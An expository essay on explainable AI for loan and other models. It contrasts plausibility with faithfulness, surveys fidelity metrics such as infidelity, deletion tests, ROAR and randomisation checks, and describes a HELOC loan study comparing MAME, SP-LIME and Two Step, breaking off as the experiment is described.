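# Whether explanations that data scientists find insightful are faithful to the model

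## What it means for an explanation to be insightful, faithful or plausible

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine learning that develops tools for showing people how a model reaches its outputs. Suppose a bank trains a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, and a data scientist wants to know why one applicant received a high risk estimate. An explanation tool draws a bar for each input, and the longest bars are for a short credit history and heavy debts. The data scientist, who has no background in lending, finds the chart insightful and concludes that credit history and debt drove the estimate. That conclusion may be false, because the model may have relied mostly on the applicant's postcode and the tool may have missed it. The chart would seem just as insightful either way. User studies in which data scientists find explanations insightful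 therefore don't establish whether those explanations describe the model correctly.

### Black-box models and the tools that explain them

A *black-box model* is one whose structure is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) gives neural networks and random forests as examples, and contrasts them with white-box models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, whose logic a person can read. It adds that a white-box model with very many variables or branches also becomes hard to follow. Financial firms use black boxes widely. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which typically adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and made up 32% of all reported uses of AI.

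A *post hoc explanation* is one that a tool computes after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts train a model on data and then apply a separate explainer to it. The explainer has its own assumptions, so its output can differ from what the model does. Many explainers produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. Others produce a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one and is shown in its place. For instance, a bank could fit a small decision tree to its loan model's approvals and refusals and show staff the tree.

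LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) derives an attribution from a surrogate model. It takes one application, generates many altered copies, records the original model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original application. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) classes LIME as a local surrogate method because it approximates the model around a single case and is not guaranteed to do so for other cases.

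SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) applies a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The inputs are the players, and their shares are called attributions. According to *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (2025), the attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. To find one input's share, SHAP averages the change it makes when added to each possible combination of the others. If the baseline risk is 12% and this applicant's estimate is 30%, SHAP has 18 percentage points to divide, perhaps +11 for credit history, +9 for debt and −2 for income. Many other divisions also add up to 18, so a correct total does not by itself show that the shares are right.

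A generalized additive model (GAM) is a different kind of thing, because it is a model that people can read without an explainer. It assigns each input its own curve and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(credit history) + …

A chart of f₂ shows how the score changes across the whole range of debt. If the GAM is itself the bank's loan model, its curves show exactly how the model computes the score. But a GAM that analysts fit to imitate a black box is a surrogate, and it can be wrong about the black box in the same ways as any other surrogate.

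SHAP is in everyday use. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the UK financial firms that already used AI used some explainability method, most often general rankings of feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on text models. Eight mentioned SHAP-based methods, seven mentioned LIME, and 11 considered the methods they used insufficient for their goals.

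### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. *Plausibility*, which some studies call alignment, is how well an explanation agrees with what the reader already believes about the subject, here lending. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing the two. They described plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. It can produce convincing reasons for a model's decision with no guarantee that the model used them.

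An explanation can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. In the loan case they might look like this:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model raises the risk estimate for heavy debts, and the chart shows debt as the largest factor. | The model has learned from skewed records that past missed payments lower the risk, and the chart shows exactly that. |
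| **Unfaithful** | The model relies on postcode, but the chart gives most of the weight to income. | The model relies on debt, but the chart gives most of the weight to the weekday on which the application arrived. |

The faithful but implausible chart is the most important one for a bank to see. A model could learn that missed payments predict good repayment if, in earlier years, staff lent to people with missed payments only after a thorough interview, so that the few who got loans repaid them well. A loan officer who objected to the chart would be right about borrowers, but the chart describes the model correctly, and the bank needs to fix the model.

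The plausible but unfaithful chart is dangerous for the opposite reason, since nobody has cause to object to it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. A reader who has only the chart can tell whether an explanation is plausible (the table's columns) but not whether it is faithful (the rows). Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by building an artificial model whose rule they know and comparing explanations with that rule.

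Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A post hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will diverge from the model for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose identifying the models, tasks and regions of the input for which an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, a LIME explanation might match the loan model closely for a salaried applicant but poorly for a self-employed one.

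Researchers disagree about whether readable models such as GAMs can be assumed to explain themselves faithfully. In *Position*, a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) treat such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. They point to attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weight parts of its input, which some researchers accepted as a readable account until later work cast doubt on them. The first view seems right for a GAM, as long as the reader sees all the curves, because nothing else enters the score. Attention weights, by contrast, are one component of a much larger computation.

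### Measured and reported insight

User studies use two kinds of evidence that an explanation gives *insight*. *Measured insight* means that participants perform better on a task when they have the explanation, and *reported insight* means that they say they understand more. Reported insight is common. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites reviews that found many evaluations relied heavily on participants' satisfaction, trust and confidence.

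How well people think they understand a model can differ from how well they can predict its decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people explanations of a simulated classifier and varied how correct the explanations were. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their success at predicting the classifier's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that self-reports are least informative when explanations are flawed, which is when readers most need a warning.

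Measured insight is firmer evidence, but how firm depends heavily on what the researchers score. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) scores participants by comparing the three features they consider most important with SHAP's ranking. A participant who has read the SHAP chart correctly therefore gets full marks whether or not SHAP has described the model correctly. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three made the same decisions on the images shown, so participants had only the explanations to go on. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable-looking explanations, so a participant could do well by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible. Both measures are objective in that they don't rely on self-report, but they don't test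 faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme example, an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would never describe how the model reached its output.

A *prediction test*, in which participants guess the model's output, bears more directly on the question because the score depends on what the model does. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lists prediction questions alongside factual questions and requests to explain the system in one's own words. It also warns that multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, because participants may recognise or guess the answer. The same person can do well on one type of question and badly on another.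 For example, some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the classifier accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

### Two meanings of "non-expert"

A "non-expert" can be someone who does not know the field in which a model operates, or someone who does not know machine learning. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes both gaps in the workplace. Data engineers easily read performance metrics and feature-importance plots but lack the contextual knowledge that guides decisions. Clinicians or energy traders have that knowledge but often know little about the statistics.

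Papers that use the word without qualification generally mean people who do not know machine learning. *Conversational Explanations* uses it this way. Studies that recruit the public online draw on a similar group. For example, *SimXAI* (2026) tested 30 lay participants on a diabetes dataset. Such people may well lack both kinds of knowledge. Expertise in another subject does not supply the missing knowledge. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study on explanations under the European Union's data-protection law, one participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me".

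Studies of data scientists usually concern a gap in domain knowledge. A *non-expert data scientist* is trained in data analysis but lacks expertise in the field where the model is applied, while a *domain expert* knows that field, with or without knowledge of machine learning. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees raised one such difficulty, in which a language-processing engineer tries to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. The engineer can read the chart fluently and still have few beliefs about medicine to check it against. Results from lay participants, who may misread the chart itself, therefore do not necessarily apply to non-expert data scientists.

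### Data scientists as the first readers

Data scientists matter here because they are often the first people in an organisation to see an explanation, and sometimes the only ones. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. At the organisations that had deployed explanations, the most common readers were machine-learning engineers, a group that in this study includes data scientists and researchers. They used explanations to debug models and to audit them before release. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next most common readers, and explanations seldom reached the people affected by the decisions.

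Those interviews are several years old, and many of the organisations belonged to a single non-profit partnership. The newer survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that explanations were most often meant for technical readers, though by a smaller margin. Of 34 respondents who had used post hoc methods, 61.8% intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for domain experts without machine-learning training and 29.4% for non-experts (respondents could choose more than one). About seven in ten worked in academia, and the question was about intended audiences, so the survey is weaker evidence about who reads explanations inside companies.

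Both studies also show that practitioners often judge explanations by their plausibility rather than their faithfulness. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally, if implicitly, treated domain experts' judgement as the ground truth for explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% had checked the correctness of explanations against expert knowledge, compared with 35.3% who had used a quantitative metric. A further 14.7% had made no check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. A bank that judged explanations this way would accept the chart that wrongly credits income and reject the one that correctly shows the error about missed payments.

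### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three types, which researchers commonly use. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users on real tasks, for example loan officers deciding actual applications with and without the explanation. It is expensive but gives the most direct evidence that an explanation helps with the work. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people simplified tasks, often with lay participants. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed proxy for quality instead of human participants.

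Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind stand-ins such as sparsity (how few inputs a model uses), and thought them most appropriate once human studies had validated the type of model. Later authors often use the category more narrowly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, describes it as checking how well the explanation reflects the model. This is usually done with a *fidelity score*, a number that software computes without human participants and that is meant to measure faithfulness. Different fidelity scores can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

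Computed tests are now much more common than user studies in machine-learning research on explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The count doesn't assess the quality of the tests, and it leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Baer and colleagues found only a small number of studies that connect the two kinds of evidence by relating the properties of explanations to how people perform with them. Experiments that do this with data scientists are even rarer, though one had 30 of them work with a loan model.

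## How faithfulness is measured without human subjects

Software computes a fidelity score by running the model on a set of inputs and measuring how far its outputs are from those the explanation implies. Researchers differ on which inputs to use and on what an explanation implies, so there are several kinds of fidelity scores.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so the simplest check is to run it and the model on the same cases and compare the outputs. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes fidelity in this sense, as agreement between the two. For numerical outputs a common score is R squared:

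R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − m)²

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate and m is the model's average output. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can report the share of cases where the model and surrogate agree.

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020), which includes the loan experiment with data scientists, fits local surrogates with the same kind of weighting as LIME. In its simplest form, its software chooses coefficients θ to make Σψ(x, z)(f(z) − z·θ)² small, where z runs over altered copies of applicant x and ψ shrinks as a copy gets further from x. It also adds penalties to limit the number of inputs and make the explanations of similar cases more alike, so the surrogate is simpler but somewhat less faithful.

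The main objection to all such scores is that matching outputs do not prove matching reasons. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan whenever A, the applicant's income on a standardised scale, is above 0. An analyst fits a surrogate that approves whenever B, the applicant's savings on the same kind of scale, is above 0. If A and B are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the share of applicants on whom the two agree is

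1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π ≈ 0.90

The formula has a simple geometric reading. Two variables with this correlation behave like readings of one round cloud of points taken along two directions about 18 degrees apart. The readings have opposite signs only in two wedges of 18 degrees each, which make up about 10% of the circle. So the surrogate matches the model on about 90% of applicants, yet the model never reads B. (With approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0, the same surrogate has an R² of only about 0.60, so even two measures of agreement can give quite different impressions.)

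Changing savings (B) while holding A fixed exposes the error. The surrogate and the model would both approve an applicant with A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. If the analyst lowers B to −0.4, the surrogate refuses the applicant but the model still approves. If the analyst shuffles savings among all the applicants, agreement falls to 50%, the level expected by chance. The surrogate is still good enough for forecasting decisions on ordinary applicants, but it would badly mislead someone who saved more in the hope of getting a loan.

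Correlated inputs also cause problems for real tools. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked whether models were most sensitive to the inputs that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. On California house prices, 6% of the checks failed for each tool. On a wine-quality dataset with eleven correlated chemical measurements, 26% failed for SHAP and 20% for LIME. The rankings were still far better than random ones.

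### Infidelity and the choice of baseline

A feature attribution makes no predictions on its own, but it does imply how much the output should change when the inputs change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a score called infidelity. In its simplest version it compares the input x with one baseline x₀, such as an average applicant:

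infidelity = ((x − x₀)·θ − (f(x) − f(x₀)))²

The first term multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by its attribution θ and sums the results, which gives the change that the explanation predicts. The second term is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

In the loan example, the infidelity of a false attribution depends heavily on the baseline. An applicant has income A = 1 and savings B = 0.95, and the false attribution gives savings a weight of 1 and income a weight of 0. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, the attribution predicts a change of 0.95. The actual change is 1, from refusal to approval, so infidelity is 0.0025, a nearly perfect score. If the baseline sets only savings to 0, the attribution still predicts a change of 0.95, but the model's decision does not change, and infidelity rises to about 0.90. The correct attribution, with all the weight on income,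 has an infidelity of zero in both cases.

The first baseline does not reveal the error because it tests only the total, and a wrong division among the inputs can still add up to that total. Yeh and colleagues' general definition therefore averages the squared gap over many perturbations, which may change subsets of the inputs, add noise to the baseline or use several baselines.

The researcher has to choose the perturbations, and Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices make different explanations optimal. If the perturbations are very small changes to one input at a time, the best explanation is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. If they set one input at a time to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, which records how much the output changes when an input is removed. A particular weighting of subsets of inputs makes Shapley values optimal, and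 SHAP estimates these values, so scoring SHAP with that weighting would favor it over other methods.

One reply is that the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) apply this idea to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed picking the reasons with a Shapley-style division of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and their illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. The regulator's guidance includes a similar example, which compares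 the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score.

The explanation's purpose doesn't settle everything, however. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice wouldn't prompt the applicant to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley rule has to justify it for this purpose, not that the rule is wrong.

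### Deletion tests

Deletion tests remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and record what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of language tasks for testing explanations, define two scores for a set r of highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose it is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which is high. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is good because, despite the name, lower values are better. If an explanation ranks all the words instead of highlighting a few, the software deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averages the results.

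These scores mean little without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random rankings, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.187 for LIME. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, so on this task the more plausible explanation was less faithful by this score. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

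Deletion tests also depend on a baseline, the value that replaces each deleted input, because an image or a loan application can't just be left with a gap. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this can happen even for a single linear model. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, so methods that rank inputs by that product come out best. If random noise is added instead, the average size of the change depends only on the weight, and methods that rank by the gradient come out best.

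A more basic objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this effect can be large. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached about 64%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the original model had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

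ROAR (remove and retrain) ranks the pixels in every image by the importance an explanation method gives them, then replaces the top fraction in both the training and test images. It then trains new models from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall further with a good ranking than with a random one. Gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) and guided backpropagation (a filtered version of the gradient) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

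Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining as the useless inputs were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different model from the one the explanation described. If accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were probably informative to the original model. If it doesn't, they may have been irrelevant or redundant. In the loan example, an analyst who removed income and retrained would get a model that uses savings and still reproduces about 90% of the decisions. Income would look almost unnecessary, even though it was the only input the original model used.

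Another reply is to build models that can handle missing inputs from the start. Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a faithful attribution must predict the effects of a set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those interventions. This answers the objection for new models, but it doesn't help an analyst explain a model that the bank already runs.

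Deletion scores are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a wrapper that detects whether a text has words missing and changes the model's output accordingly. On one dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66, and of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. The result shows that a high score can come entirely from how a model handles damaged inputs, though a bank has little reason to cheat this way.

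### Randomisation checks

Randomisation checks are less demanding, since they test only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In the first check, the researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new maps with the originals. In the second, they train a model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly change, they cannot be describing what the model learned.

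Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even after the researchers randomised the whole network, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model.

Looking at the attribution maps was a poor way to judge whether they were faithful to the model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A data scientist would probably have found that map convincing.

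*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It trained models on images that contained more than one object, with a label that depended on only one of them. For example, one model learned to recognise the shape in a picture and another learned to recognise the digit in the same picture. Guided backpropagation also passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from its maps for a random model. A method's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs.

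Passing a check is weak evidence of faithfulness. The savings surrogate in the loan example misrepresents how the model makes decisions, but it would easily pass the second check. The surrogate depends on the model's outputs, so an analyst who refitted it to a model with shuffled decisions would get a different one.

### Models with planted reasons

Researchers can make a model base its predictions on a reason they chose, then test whether an explanation method identifies that reason, as they did with the images containing several objects. They can also test fidelity scores by checking whether an explanation that gives the chosen reason scores better than one that doesn't.

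*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests faithfulness metrics without human subjects, for explanations that language models write in words. It uses pairs of models edited to give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one model answers no because the edit changed her occupation to researcher, and the other answers no because the edit changed it to lawyer. For the first model, the explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful and the one that mentions a lawyer is not. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs for which it does this, and guessing would achieve 0.50.

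One study tested seven metrics on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Several metrics measure whether altering the model's written reasoning changes its answer. One replaces the reasoning with dots, which should change the answer if the model relied on the reasoning. Another paraphrases the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged.

None of the seven metrics beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight measurements. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other, so testing only the first model would have made it look like a good metric. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance. The metrics that were tested on models of up to 72 billion parameters did not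 improve consistently with model size.

Two features of the design may make the results look worse than they are. A tie counts as a failure, so metrics that output only yes or no scored close to zero. With a graded version of the dots metric, diagnosticity on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.82. The edits also did not always plant the intended reasons. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave a higher probability to the explanation that was supposed to be faithful, and on the analogy task it did less than half the time. But on fact-checking the edits almost always worked, so failed edits are unlikely to explain the sharp difference between the two models on that task.

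The study shows that a metric needs to be tested on cases with a known answer, even when the argument for it is plausible. It concerns written explanations, so it does not show that infidelity or comprehensiveness would do as badly on SHAP charts.

### Whether the scores agree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in different orders. Their example is a model with four inputs, all switched on, and an output of 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three attributions, and for the two deletion scores they take the two inputs with the highest values as the highlighted set:

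| Attribution to inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution does best on each score. The first attribution exactly matches the change in output when any single input is removed, which is all that infidelity tests here. But the inputs interact. Removing input 3 alone lowers the output by only 2, and removing input 4 alone lowers it by only 1, yet removing both lowers it by 19. The model is still reasonably well behaved, since switching an input on never lowers its output.

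Beyond the constructed example, there is evidence from practice that faithfulness scores often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that a method at the top of one metric's ranking was often at the bottom of another's. For written explanations, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose examples for prompts. The metrics disagreed substantially, which changed which examples were chosen and how much they helped the model. Data scientists face a similar problem when two explanation tools contradict each other.

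Researchers differ on why the scores conflict. The scores may all measure the same thing, but imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that they test different claims. Highlighting a set of inputs could mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Both claims are about the model's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false. On this view, better measurement will not make the scores converge, and the analyst has to decide which claim matters for the job.

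That account fits the four-input example well, because all three scores there are computed exactly and still conflict. It explains Zaman and Srivastava's results less well, since metrics there often failed to score the true reason above the alternatives, even when the researchers had planted it. Some disagreement probably arises because metrics test different claims, and some because the metrics are poor. An analyst who sees two scores conflict can't tell which is the cause without a case where the answer is known.

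### What a high score supports

A high score is evidence of how the model behaves on inputs like those in the test. The savings surrogate's 90% agreement supports predictions of the model's decisions for similar applicants, but it doesn't show that the model uses savings.

The other scores have similar limits. Low infidelity means that an attribution predicts the effect of the changes the researcher tried, from the baseline the researcher chose. If comprehensiveness is well above that of a random ranking, the highlighted inputs probably matter to the model, especially if the result holds after retraining or with a different replacement value, but the other inputs may matter too. Passing a randomisation check rules out only an explanation that ignores the model. A tool that finds planted reasons can find reasons of that kind, which may be simpler than the ones in a bank's own model.

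*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several metrics and where they disagree. For a loan model, the most useful additions would be the baseline, the inputs the test changed, and the score of a random explanation, because a figure such as 0.19 can't be interpreted without them. Even a full report would not show whether reading the explanation helps people predict the model's behavior.

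## A loan study that measured both insight and faithfulness

Ramamurthy and colleagues measured both insight and faithfulness for the same three explanation methods. They computed fidelity scores and had 30 data scientists without expertise in finance use the explanations to predict a loan model's outputs. Participants who used the team's own method, Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations (MAME), predicted the outputs far better than those who used either of the other two. But the fidelity scores showed that MAME was no more faithful than one of them on the same loan data and the same type of model.

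### How MAME builds its explanations

LIME explains one case at a time, so a bank with 1,000 applicants gets 1,000 explanations. A single explanation of the whole model is easier to read, but it hides differences between groups of applicants. MAME produces a tree that contains both. Each applicant has a separate explanation at the bottom, larger and larger groups share explanations further up, and one explanation covers everybody at the top.

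To build the tree, the software makes this sum as small as it can:

Σᵢ [ Σψ(xᵢ, z)(f(z) − z·θᵢ)² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β Σwᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

Here θᵢ is the explanation for applicant i, a list with one coefficient for each input. The first term is the LIME-style measure of fit to the model, summed over all applicants.

The second term keeps explanations short by penalizing ‖θᵢ‖₁, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. For the loan data, the team chose αᵢ so that each explanation at the bottom of the tree used five of the 22 inputs.

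The third term makes explanations more similar by penalising the distance between them. Suppose one applicant's coefficients for debt and credit history are −0.30 and 0.20, and another's are −0.26 and 0.17. The distance is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. Giving both applicants −0.28 and 0.185 would remove the penalty but make the fit slightly worse for each. When β is zero, there is no penalty and every applicant keeps an ordinary LIME explanation. The software then raises β by 1% at a time, and more and more explanations become identical and merge until only one is left. Afterwards it refits each group's explanation using only the first two terms.

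The weights wᵢⱼ determine which pairs of applicants the third term links. An analyst can use them to link cases that an expert considers alike. The team had no such advice, so it sorted the applicants by the model's predicted probability of repayment and linked only neighbours. Explanations can merge only along links, so each group is an unbroken run of applicants in the sorted list. One group might contain everyone with a prediction between 20% and 40%. Such groups are convenient in an experiment where participants have to guess the prediction.

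All three methods in the study start from the same LIME explanations, which may have been rough. *Supplement for Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues) reports using only ten altered copies of each applicant because more would have slowed the software. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, used 15,000 in its simulated experiments. With ten copies and 22 inputs, many sets of coefficients could fit the copies perfectly, so the choice among them depends heavily on the sparsity term.

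### The two rival methods

Ribeiro and colleagues also introduced the first rival, SP-LIME ("SP" stands for "submodular pick"). It selects a few LIME explanations for people who want to judge a whole model but don't have time to read hundreds. Each input gets an importance score, the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all cases. SP-LIME then looks for the set of explanations whose inputs have the highest total importance, counting each input once, by greedily adding the explanation that raises the total most at each step.

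Suppose the importance scores are 10 for debt, 8 for credit history, 5 for income and 3 for recent inquiries. Ann's explanation uses debt and credit history, Bob's uses debt and income, and Cara's uses income and inquiries. SP-LIME picks Ann first, for a total of 18. Bob would then add only 5, because Ann's explanation already covers debt, while Cara would add 8. So SP-LIME picks Cara next, even though the inputs in Bob's explanation have a higher total score (15) than those in hers (8).

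SP-LIME gives readers a variety of explanations, but it doesn't sort applicants into groups. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on other tasks. In one, people recruited online read explanations of six documents and chose which of two text classifiers would work better in the real world. They chose better when SP-LIME had selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random. To compare SP-LIME with MAME, Ramamurthy and colleagues had SP-LIME select four explanations, then divided the loan applicants among them.

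The second rival, Two Step, does form groups. It computes all the LIME explanations first and then clusters them by minimising

Σᵢ‖ωᵢ − θᵢ‖² + β Σwᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

where ωᵢ is the finished LIME explanation for applicant i. The second part is the same as in MAME. The first part keeps each new explanation close to the old one, whereas MAME keeps it close to the model's outputs. The model f does not appear in the formula at all, so nothing at this stage checks whether a shared explanation still fits the model. Two Step used the same links between neighbouring predictions, so its groups are also unbroken runs.

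For each group, Two Step reports each input's median LIME coefficient. Each LIME explanation uses only five inputs, and an input's median is zero if fewer than half of the group's explanations use it. A large, varied group could therefore have a nearly empty explanation.

### The loan experiment

The experiment used a public dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO on applicants for home-equity lines of credit (HELOC). It gives 23 numerical inputs from each applicant's financial record, such as the number of late payments, and whether the applicant repaid in full or defaulted. The team removed one input, an external credit score, because it summarised the others. To save time, they kept only the first 1,000 usable records. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on three-quarters of those records and drew the test cases from the rest.

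The participants came from three technology companies. The team randomly assigned ten to each explanation method and did not tell them which one they had. Each participant played the role of a loan officer and reviewed ten applicants.

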